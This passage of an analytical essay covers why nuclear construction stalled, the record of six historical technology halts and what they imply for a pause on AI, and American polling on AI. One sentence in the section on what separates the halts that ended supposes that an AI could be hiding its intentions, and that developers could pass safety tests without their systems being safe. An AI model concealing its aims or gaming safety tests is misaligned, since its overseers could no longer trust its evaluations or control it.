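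The industry also made itself vulnerable. Koomey and Hultman report that some utilities began construction with as little as 10% of the design complete, so they would have had to make changes even if the rules had stayed the same. One public power company in Washington State tried to build five plants on three sites with three different designs. The project ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

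Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of one common type of plant into 61 parts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor design had not changed. The 1988 report, the last from the government database they used, attributed the increase to a rush of new safety rules and the rework that followed. It also cited managers' reactions to the rules, poor preparation and low morale.

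They then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise to safety staff and procedures that interfered with work on the site, and another 30% to research and development. They attributed most of the rest to a decline in workers' performance that no rule directly required. In one set of interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because too many crews were working in the same space.

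The 30% is only a rough guide to regulation's share. The shell's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Some of the research was also about safety. Westinghouse, for example, changed the design so that air could cool the reactor without an operator's help, and the new steel shell had to be five times as thick.

Forsyth and colleagues attributed 22.2% of overruns to the regulator and 40.6% to designers and managers. In what they call a stylised exercise, they compared two model plants of 1987, one typical and one well run. The typical plant took 98 months to build, compared with 72 for the well-run one, and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. To divide the blame, they assumed a level of competence for the engineers and builders. They then treated the remaining rework as the result of an unfinished design and assigned it all to the regulator.

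Their method also leaves out part of the cost of regulation. Both model plants faced the same regulator, so expenses the rules imposed on well-run and badly run plants alike do not count as overruns. Forsyth and colleagues quote an older account from the same database that attributed most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to work done for accountability, including regulatory reviews, inspections, tests and the companies' own checks. Regulation's share could therefore be well above a quarter.

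Even an exact share would not show how much of the expense was excessive. Koomey and Hultman argue that stricter rules were at least partly justified after the country's worst reactor accident. Some of the extra cost may have been necessary to make reactors safe, and the fixed-price deals of the 1960s had left it out. Showing that the rules went too far would require comparing what each rule cost with the harm it prevented, and none of these studies does that.

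### Slower demand and riskier markets

Utilities ordered so many reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing at about 7% a year, as it had since around 1960. After the oil crises of the 1970s, demand grew at about 3%. Over the twelve years it might take to plan and build a plant, demand rises by 125% at 7% a year, but by only 43% at 3%. A utility that planned for 7% growth and got 3% would therefore need only about a third of the new capacity it had planned.

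In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that by 2016 the United States would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* put the actual need at about 500, based on average consumption. Surplus capacity appeared almost immediately. Utilities like to have 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand. According to Koomey and Hultman, this margin reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

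This explanation fits the collapse in orders better than any accident does. Csereklyei also found that energy consumption influenced reactor construction around the world, while interest rates and inflation had no significant effect. High interest rates may have hurt American utilities, but they do not seem to explain the wider pattern. Slow demand can't be the full explanation, because coal power continued to expand as utilities that still wanted new power stations increasingly chose other kinds instead of nuclear ones.

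A change in the electricity market may explain why orders for nuclear plants did not recover, though it came several years after orders had collapsed and so can't have caused the collapse. Utilities had been able to recover the cost of a plant from customers who had no other supplier. A 1978 law opened the way for independent producers, and Peter Bradford, a former nuclear regulator, argued that this moved the risk of overruns and cancellations from customers to investors, who did not want it. Electricity from outside the utilities rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995.

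In *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) examined when each of 79 countries connected its first sizeable reactor between 1950 and 2018, to find out why nuclear power had not spread to more countries. Growing demand, a large economy, dependence on imported energy and closeness to a major supplier explained most of the pattern, and accidents played only a minor part. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors had both fast-growing demand and the means to build one. This is good evidence about why countries without reactors did not build any, but it does not explain why countries with many reactors stopped building more.

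### Local opponents and the price of a plant

Opponents can make a plant more expensive without blocking it, by going to court, demanding hearings, or persuading a state agency to add conditions. Benson argued that these tactics work best in democracies where regional governments have real power. The people near a plant bear most of the danger, while its electricity may go to homes hundreds of miles away. A local or state government gives nearby residents an existing organisation through which to oppose the plant, and its politicians have little reason to care about benefits elsewhere.

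Benson tested whether strong environmental politics raised the cost of nuclear plants, using American nuclear and coal plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Nuclear plants cost more in states where environmental politics were strong, but coal plants did not. If those states were simply expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more there too. The comparison is useful because many environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power.

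A second test used 1,340 observations of power plants around the world. In democracies, decentralised government was associated with higher costs for nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants, but not for oil or gas plants. This is roughly what one would expect if local opposition raised costs. Wind and solar farms fit less well, because decentralisation was associated with *lower* costs for them in the most democratic countries, and Benson had no clear explanation for this.

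Benson had no direct measure of opposition, only of the political conditions that help it. Other factors also make nuclear plants in particular more expensive in certain states. Diablo Canyon in California began commercial operation about a decade late, after large protests and repeated interventions by state agencies. Earthquakes were among the protesters' main worries, and in 1981 it emerged that reversed pipes had virtually disabled the plant's earthquake protection. Some of the delay came from opposition and some from this serious mistake, and a statistical comparison of states cannot separate the two.

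Governments can also reduce local opposition by sharing the benefits. Benson writes that Japan routinely paid the municipalities, fishermen and farmers near new plants, and built reactors faster and more cheaply than the United States. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the payments suggest that some opponents would accept a plant if they were compensated.

### What coal and oil interests did after Chernobyl

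Coal, oil and gas producers had a reason to encourage opposition to nuclear power, since every reactor took business from them. Makarin and colleagues looked for signs that these producers had used Chernobyl to do so.

Compared with other companies, fossil-fuel companies gave about 40% more in campaign donations in the 1986 election cycle and 49% more over the next decade. The increase came mainly from companies that had not been donating. Among those that donated, the amounts did not clearly change. Both percentages were statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

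Then they compared the donations with votes in Congress between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were no less likely to support nuclear power. Afterwards, the same members voted against it more often when they received more of this money, mostly on closely contested bills. The money may have changed their votes, or companies may have given to politicians who were already changing their minds.

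Newspapers showed a similar pattern. Makarin and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify articles about nuclear energy in the three largest dailies in each state. After the accident, papers that had relied more on fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles, about a fifth more for a doubling of the advertising share. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertisements, so editors may have been protecting existing income without being asked.

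In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these MPs each made about three more anti-nuclear speeches every two years, compared with an average of one speech every four years among all MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health in general. However, the increase began only in 1987, as an election approached. The government had defeated a long miners' strike two years earlier and wanted nuclear power partly to weaken the unions, so the miners also had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to the accident.

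The study is fairly good evidence that rival industries took advantage of public alarm. This differs from simple messages winning because people like to repeat them. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which fits this account. Neither version shows that lobbying stopped a particular plant. In the United States there were no new plant orders for lobbying to stop, and the British parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters.

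Makarin and colleagues also estimated how the slowdown affected health. After Chernobyl, each country's annual growth in reactors fell by 0.301 on average, or about 389 fewer reactors across 34 countries over 38 years. They calculated that each additional nuclear plant would save about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, for a total of roughly 318 million years of life lost to the slowdown.

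They warn against taking this number literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that having fewer reactors might have prevented. The estimate has two further problems. They measured the health benefit per plant but multiplied it by the number of missing reactors, and many plants have more than one reactor. They also attribute 141 million of the lost life-years to the United States by assuming that Chernobyl prevented 173 American reactors, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors there long before the accident.

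The slowdown may also have made nuclear power less safe, because older reactors and older designs have more accidents. Democracies kept their old reactors running, and after Chernobyl the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to those in other countries.

### Germany closed plants that worked

High building costs can't explain why a country would close a plant it has already built. Germany closed such plants by law, which makes it the clearest case of politics stopping nuclear power. The law changed several times:

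- *2002.* A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed an exit that it had negotiated with the utilities two years earlier. The law banned new plants and allowed each existing one to produce a limited amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years.
- *2010.* Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the ban on new plants but extended the lives of existing ones by an average of 12 years.
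- *2011.* Three days after the Fukushima accident began, the government withdrew the extensions. Within three months it had decided to end nuclear power by 2022, Poberejsky and Gex note, well before investigators had established what went wrong in Japan. Eight of the country's 17 reactors never returned to service.
- *2023.* The last three reactors closed in April. The government had kept them running for a few extra months because Russia had cut its gas supplies.

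Utilities replaced much of the lost electricity by burning more fossil fuel. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), cited by Makarin and colleagues, estimate the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year, much of it from air pollution.

Whether the closures were too cautious depends on the accidents they prevented. Suppose a major accident would cost €300 billion. At €3 billion a year, closing eight reactors is worthwhile only if keeping them open would carry at least a 1% chance of such an accident each year, or one accident in every 800 years of a reactor's operation. Makarin and colleagues put the risk of serious core damage in older American reactors at one in 20,000 years of operation. At that rate, an accident would have to cost €7.5 trillion to justify the closures. If engineers have underestimated the risk tenfold, the figure falls to €750 billion.

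On these numbers the closures look like overshoot, although critics reply that such calculations ignore people's aversion to catastrophe.

Germany is a weaker example of a sudden rush away from nuclear power. The 2002 phase-out law was a compromise that gave the utilities about two more decades, and supporters of nuclear power reopened it. The deadline that Merkel's government set in 2011 was close to the date when the last plant would have closed under the original law. After Fukushima, the government mainly cancelled an extension that was only months old, although it also closed eight reactors much earlier than planned. The stronger evidence for lock-in is that a severe energy shortage later delayed the final closures by only three and a half months.

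## Do partial halts end, and what do they do to innovation?

A pause is a moderate measure only if it ends. In 2023, Bostrom feared that alarm about AI might lead to a permanent ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, might backfire. The last is that governments adopt a brief moratorium to give safety work time to catch up, and it "calcifies into a de facto permaban". They might also keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

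Germany's three-month moratorium of 2011 is the usual example of a partial halt, but many governments and scientists have tried others, and some ended when they were supposed to.

### Why might people keep extending a pause?

Bostrom suggested two mechanisms in a footnote. One is that people give much more weight to what is about to happen than to anything later, like a swimmer who resolves to go in and then balks at the cold water. Suppose launching a very powerful AI has a downside of 10 on the day, because it is frightening, and brings benefits of 15 afterwards. Suppose also that people count anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Launching today is then worth 7.5 − 10, or −2.5, while launching next year is worth half of (15 − 10), or +2.5. Everyone sincerely agrees to launch next year, but a year later the calculation is the same, so they postpone again.

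The other mechanism works even if everyone is consistent. Most people with influence are neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait a few decades for a safer launch. By the time they are old, younger people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

Bostrom thought that competition would probably prevent endless delay, so the risk depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company pauses to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, especially if it came from a popular movement that stigmatised superintelligence rather than from officials' practical judgement. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition would be the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

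When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, one commenter dismissed its list of dangers as mostly straw men. The commenter argued that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This answers the complaint that a "brief" pause would overrun, because the pause would have no deadline. But requiring agreement would also make the pause harder to end, since a few governments could keep it going by refusing to agree.

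Another commenter suspected that Bostrom's own model would never launch anything. If it advises waiting three years, and people run it again a year later, won't it advise three more? The model's formula for the best waiting time, in its simplest version, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance that launching now would kill everyone and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, which Bostrom set at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400.

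If *p* is 50% and falls by a tenth each year (which makes *r* about 0.105), the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later *p* is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years, so the plan stays on schedule and the objection fails. But the objection holds if researchers keep expecting safety work to cut the risk by a tenth each year and the risk stays at 50%. The model's best wait is then 9.4 years every time they recalculate it, so they could extend a pause for ever without being inconsistent.

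Whether a long pause is too long is a separate question. Bostrom's model includes only the interests of people alive today. A third commenter reworked a case with a 20% initial risk, where the model's optimal wait is eight months. The wait grows to 11 years if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations.

### Two halts that ended on schedule

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from the DNA of different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and about putting genes from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, into bacteria that might escape. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them.

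Seven months later about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match precautions to the danger. Low-risk work could resume in ordinary laboratories, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They advised against a few experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and relied on an advisory committee to revise them. As work continued without the feared accidents, the NIH repeatedly relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

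In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this work, the city council stopped the riskier experiments in July 1976 and asked a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the matter. The board heard both sides and recommended going ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council agreed in February 1977, so this halt also lasted about seven months. The case is useful alongside Asilomar, where critics could say that the scientists had merely given themselves permission.

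The original pause had the advantage that the scientists involved were few, knew each other, and expected to resume soon. Even so, it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was using the same techniques in a secret biological weapons programme.

Switzerland's halt was set to end on a fixed date rather than when a condition was met. In September 1990, Swiss voters rejected a complete exit from nuclear power, with 47% in favour, and accepted a ten-year moratorium on new plants, with 55% in favour. Existing reactors kept running. The moratorium lapsed in 2000, and in 2003 voters rejected another ten-year moratorium by 58% to 42%. A new law then set out how to license reactors, and in 2008 power companies applied to build three.

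Four years after Chernobyl, an anti-nuclear campaign won a pause by popular vote, and the pause ended on its scheduled date. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that public mobilisation turns pauses into bans.

The Swiss government suspended the three applications within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2017 voters accepted an energy law that forbids permits for new plants, and it took effect the following year. The government asked parliament in August 2025 to lift that ban. Switzerland has therefore had two halts, the second beginning 18 years after the first ended, and has not opened a new reactor since 1984. Ending a halt makes a technology legal again but does not ensure that anyone will want to build it.

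### California's compromise has lasted fifty years

The Californian halt began as the moderate alternative to a harsher one. In June 1976 the state's voters were due to decide on Proposition 15. The official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, sets out its terms:

- After one year, it would have forbidden new construction and limited existing plants to 60% of their licensed power, unless operators accepted full liability for accidents.
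- After five years, existing plants would have had to reduce their power by 10% a year, unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that their safety and waste systems worked.

Supporters presented these terms as sensible safeguards. Opponents called them a thinly disguised moratorium, as *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (2011) recounts.

State legislators passed a milder package just before the vote. It exempted existing plants and some already under construction, but stopped the state from approving new ones until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. On 8 June voters defeated Proposition 15, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. The milder law is still in force.

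*AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by California's Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, explains why. The state can't meet the condition itself, because permanent disposal is a federal responsibility. The federal government was supposed to begin taking used fuel from power plants in 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the project ran into lawsuits, mismanagement, licensing delays and rising costs. The California Energy Commission has never been able to report that a disposal method exists. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 after a power company challenged it, reasoning that safety was a federal matter but a state could refuse plants whose waste might bring unknown costs.

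Legislators can repeal the law without waiting for a waste site, but a repeal bill has to pass several committees. In April 2007 one failed in the first committee by four votes to two, with several members absent, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007). The Sierra Club, which supports the law, counts half a dozen failed attempts to get around it in twenty years (*Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, 2026). Another bill to amend the law failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305*.

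The same month, Lisa Calderon, a Democrat in the state assembly, introduced a bill that would have allowed reactor designs licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). In April a committee blocked a similar bill for small reactors. Calderon then replaced the exemption in her own bill with a request for a study, the Sierra Club notes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to his press release *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026). In a later version of the bill tracked by CalMatters, the study is due by 1 January 2028.

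A halt can last partly because it discourages people from gathering the information they would need to reconsider it. When California's energy agencies modelled the route to clean electricity in 2021, they left out new nuclear plants because the state's moratorium ruled them out, according to Calderon. The state has since passed a law that expressly allows officials to evaluate them.

The law's defenders can reply that it is working as written, since the waste still has nowhere to go. The Sierra Club complains that the recent bills hardly mentioned the waste. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that many legislators now care less about waste than about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. Opponents of new reactors say that solar power, wind and batteries are cheaper and quicker to build. The length of California's halt shows that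 its condition was hard to meet, but it doesn't show that the caution was excessive.

It is also unclear how many reactors the law prevented. San Diego's power company abandoned its Sundesert project in 1978 after the state refused to exempt the project from the law. But utilities across the country were cancelling plants by then, and the law may have made little practical difference for decades. Diablo Canyon, which the law did not cover, opened in 1985. It is now California's last nuclear plant, and in 2022 the state postponed its closure to 2030.

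### Sweden set a date for closing its reactors, then missed it

Swedish voters had three options in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and all of them promised to end nuclear power eventually:

- *Line 1* allowed up to twelve reactors, including those still under construction, and would phase them out when the economy could manage without them. It received 18.9% of the vote.
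- *Line 2* said the same but added demands for energy saving and public ownership. It received 39.1%.
- *Line 3* would stop construction and close the six working reactors within ten years. It received 38.7%.

The compromise beat the strictest option by less than half a percentage point. Parliament then decided that the last reactor should close by 2010.

In the meantime the industry finished the reactors it had begun, so Sweden went from six working reactors to twelve within five years of voting to give them up. In 1997 the governing party and its allies dropped the deadline of 2010 for closing them, and by 2010 only two had closed for political reasons. Nuclear plants still produced more than 40% of Sweden's electricity after the original deadline had passed, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

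The ban on additional reactors lasted longer. From 1987 Swedish law also forbade companies to draw up plans or estimate costs for a new one. Critics called this the "thought ban", and parliament repealed it in 2006. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. Since January 2024 the law has not limited the number of reactors, and the state now offers loans for new ones. Owners closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020, mainly for economic reasons, and six of the original twelve remain.

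Sweden's compromise failed in the opposite direction to the one Bostrom feared. The country backed away from its promise to give up nuclear power when keeping the promise would have meant closing working plants. Yet Swedish companies waited thirty years to regain permission to build a reactor, so a pro-nuclear Swede could reasonably describe the same history as a long ban.

### European approvals resumed, but farmers planted little

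After October 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) products for more than five years. Several governments blocked approvals, though no law imposed a freeze. In June 1999 five of these governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) said they would keep blocking approvals until the Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply.

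The Union could meet this condition itself, and it did. The rules took full effect in April 2004, and the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn the following month. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused unjustified delays. It is hard to tell how much the complaint hastened the end of the freeze.

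The halt ended for imports but hardly ended for crops grown in Europe. European farms feed their animals large quantities of GM soya, and the Commission has approved dozens of products for import. But European farmers grow only one type of GM maize, mostly in Spain, on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in the United States. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban a GM crop without disputing its safety, and more than half of them quickly did so.

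A separate agreement may matter more. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventionally bred ones. If the agreement lasts, gene editing will have avoided the stigma attached to the older technique, though more than 25 years after the freeze began.

### A funding limit with no end written into it

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old. Bush wanted to use the existing lines without encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos. The White House said there were more than sixty lines, but only about twenty turned out to be usable.

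This was a compromise between funding all of the research and funding none of it. Researchers could still do the work with private or state money, and in 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for it.

Bush set no end date or condition for lifting the limit, because his objection was moral and new evidence about safety could not settle it. Congress twice passed bills to widen the funding, and he vetoed both. Barack Obama revoked the limit by executive order in March 2009, seven weeks into his presidency. Opponents sued, and the courts finally dismissed their case in 2013. Part of the compromise survives, because Congress still forbids federal spending on the destruction of embryos, as it has since 1996.

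Here are the six cases together:

| What stopped | What was supposed to end the halt | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | A review of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Most work resumed from 1975 under strict rules | Much looser rules apply |
| New reactors in California, 1976 | Federal approval of a way to dispose of waste | Nobody has met the condition, and repeal bills have failed | In force, with a study due by 2028 |
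| Extra reactors in Sweden, 1980, with all to close by 2010 | Nothing specified | The closing date lapsed, and parliament allowed replacements in 2010 | New reactors are legal |
| New reactors in Switzerland, 1990 | The passing of ten years | It lapsed in 2000, and voters refused another ten years | A separate ban has applied since 2018, which the government proposed lifting in 2025 |
| Approval of GM products in Europe, from 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals resumed in 2004 | Imports are common, but farmers grow one GM crop |
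| Federal money for new stem-cell lines, 2001 | Nothing specified | A new president lifted the limit in 2009 | The 2001 limit is gone, but the older ban on paying for embryo destruction remains |

### What did the halts do to research?

The best measurement concerns stem cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, tries to estimate how much research the United States would have produced without the 2001 policy. Because the field was new and growing everywhere, they compared American output with foreign output, not just with its own earlier level. They counted later papers by American and foreign scientists that cited the papers on which the field was built, then did the same for areas of biology that the policy did not affect. If Americans fell behind only in stem cells, the policy was the likely reason.

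American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the limit. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and research then recovered even though the limit remained. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. They could find private money or collaborate with people who had access to newer cell lines. Researchers without such connections presumably found it harder to stay in the field.

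The estimate measures how far a compromise held Americans back relative to foreigners. The world as a whole may have lost less research, because foreign teams could have made some of the missing discoveries. Papers are also an imperfect guide to medical progress. Still, the partial halt caused a large early loss, and well-connected people then found ways round the restrictions.

The evidence on GM crops is weaker, but the effects look longer-lasting. A 2003 review for the European Commission by Karine Lheureux and colleagues found that applications for field trials in the European Union had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. About six in ten of the companies surveyed had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. A company has little reason to field-test a crop if it doubts anyone will be allowed to grow it.

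But the freeze coincided with a consumer revolt. Supermarkets were promising to remove GM ingredients, and activists were tearing up trial plots. Companies would have cancelled some of these projects even if approvals had continued. When the survey asked about unclear rules and poor public acceptance, respondents complained of both.

The effect may have reached beyond Europe. In *The contraction of agbiotech product quality innovation* (2009), Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett tracked the development of GM crops meant to benefit consumers, for example through better nutrition or flavour. Fewer new projects began after the late 1990s, about when Europe stopped approving GM products, though the timing alone does not prove that the freeze was responsible. The decline may have hurt the technology's reputation, because the crops that survived mostly helped farmers control weeds and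 insects, and shoppers could see little benefit for themselves.

*What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?* (Michel Berthélemy, 2012) examined nuclear patents from twelve wealthy countries between 1974 and 2008. Countries that built more plants and spent more on research produced more inventions. Cancelling plants reduced invention, as did regulators' orders to close plants temporarily, but regulatory inspections were associated with more patents. An inspection can give engineers a problem to solve in a plant that will keep running, whereas cancelling a plant means losing a customer for new technology.

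That contrast supports the case for regulating a technology without stopping it. But Berthélemy used cancelled plants to measure political reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and many American cancellations came from slow demand and high costs. Some of the apparent damage from politics may therefore have come from a poor market.

Nobody has measured the effect of the recombinant DNA pause in a similar way. Seven months was probably too short to matter much, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, while the strictest rules were in force. But the rules did affect how people worked. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin in bacteria with natural human DNA had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England because the American rules required so much containment. Genentech and its partners built their insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules treated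 more leniently, and succeeded first.

### What separates the halts that ended?

An end date worked in Switzerland but failed in Sweden because political inaction had opposite effects in the two countries. The Swiss moratorium expired automatically, and its supporters had to win another vote to keep it. Sweden's phase-out required somebody to shut down working power stations as the date approached, and nobody with enough votes wanted to.

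Inaction also explains much of why California's halt has lasted. Opponents need a majority at every stage to lift it, so supporters can keep it by winning in a single committee. If the 1976 law had expired every ten years unless legislators renewed it, its supporters would have needed those majorities instead. They might well have succeeded in 1986, just after Chernobyl, but would probably have found it harder by 2026.

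Conditions for lifting a halt worked when the people who set them could also meet them. European governments asked for labelling rules that they could write themselves, and Berg and his colleagues asked for a review that they could organise. California waited for a decision by the federal government, which has now missed its own deadline by 28 years. The condition is technically possible to meet, since Finland has built a deep repository for its used fuel, but Californians cannot meet it themselves.

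A pause on AI that lasted until developers could *prove* their systems safe might be worse still. It may never end, because nobody knows how to give such a proof for an AI that could be hiding its intentions. Bostrom wrote that allowing development once it met a safety standard might be better in theory than a moratorium, but that sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely. A list of tests would allow the pause to end, but companies might pass them without their systems being safe.

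A trusted reviewing body seems to help, but it isn't enough. The NIH committee could relax the recombinant DNA rules gradually, so nobody had to choose between keeping them all and dropping them all. The residents' board did something similar for Cambridge, where people might not have trusted Harvard's assurances. Yet the European Food Safety Authority, founded in 2002, has repeatedly judged GM crops safe, and governments that disliked those crops have banned them anyway. Its scientists could answer questions about toxicity, but many opponents objected to corporate control of seeds or industrial farming.

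The restriction on stem-cell funding does not fit any of these explanations. It had no end date, no condition for ending and no reviewing body, and it ended because the president could cancel it with a signature. That also makes the ending fragile, because a later president could sign a different order.

The evidence for Bostrom's distinction between technical judgement and popular mobilisation is also mixed. Scientists began the shortest halt, and an angry public supported the European freeze and California's law. But the Swiss halt ended on time even though campaigners had won it.

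### How much can six cases show?

These six cases show that a pause can end and that a compromise can last for fifty years, but we can't tell from them how often either happens, because they aren't a random sample. They are well known, and a halt often becomes well known because people are still arguing about it. Three of the cases also concern nuclear power, so the same accidents affected all three.

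Even a neat pattern would be weak evidence. Suppose three of six halts had reachable endings, and only those three ended. If having a reachable ending made no difference, that match would still occur by chance one time in twenty. The real pattern is less neat, since the stem-cell limit ended without any such provision. It also depends on what counts as ending. Europe's GM freeze ended in 2004 if the measure is imports, but a plant breeder in France would say that it never did.

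Other cases would change the tally. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and, in a pattern that resembles Asilomar, it resumed in 2017 once it had a system for reviewing them. In Italy, by contrast, voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new plants, 94% of voters rejected the idea in a 2011 referendum, according to AI Impacts. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on test explosions collapsed in 1961, but two years later a treaty permanently banned all tests except those underground.

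Nearly all of these halts also allowed the work to continue elsewhere. The Harvard team flew to England, American stem-cell researchers worked with foreign colleagues, and seed companies could test their crops in North America. This limited the damage to innovation and helped end some halts by showing what happened where the work continued. A strictly enforced global pause on AI would leave nowhere to continue the work. Bostrom worried most about that case, and these six halts provide the least evidence about it.

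## Is the public divided over AI?

After the accident at Three Mile Island, most Americans would have accepted a temporary halt followed by stricter rules, although the debate was becoming more entrenched. Surveys can show whether opinion on AI is similar, but three questions are easy to confuse: whether people are worried, whether parties or age groups differ, and whether opinions cluster around one position or two. A country is united if nearly everyone is worried, but split if half the people want a ban and half want no rules, even if each party contains the same mix of the two.

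### How worried are people?

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right, and 8% that it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describe the results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share who thought it was too fast at 63%, even though 16% of people chose "not sure".

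Answers depend on the wording, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited people. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the margin varied a lot. In Pew's survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle option, equally concerned and excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Some of the apparent enthusiasm in a survey like Quinnipiac's may come from people who would have chosen a middle answer.

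Bostrom feared in late 2023 that public concern about AI would keep rising past the level he considered useful, but on Pew's measure it had already stopped rising. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% for the next three years. Gallup, which asked different questions, found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

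Many people also worry about the worst outcomes. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". But a person can be somewhat concerned about a possibility and still think it improbable. When The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was *likely* to cause human extinction, 27% said yes.

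Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off that list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. The headline of Jain's piece, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, is too strong, since people can care about a danger and still put other issues first. But these voters resemble the moderates in the earlier election example, so a small group that votes only on AI could have more influence than they do.

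Americans are gloomier about AI than most people elsewhere. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported a Gallup survey in which positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But people can feel positive about AI and still expect bad effects from it. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

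### The parties have changed places

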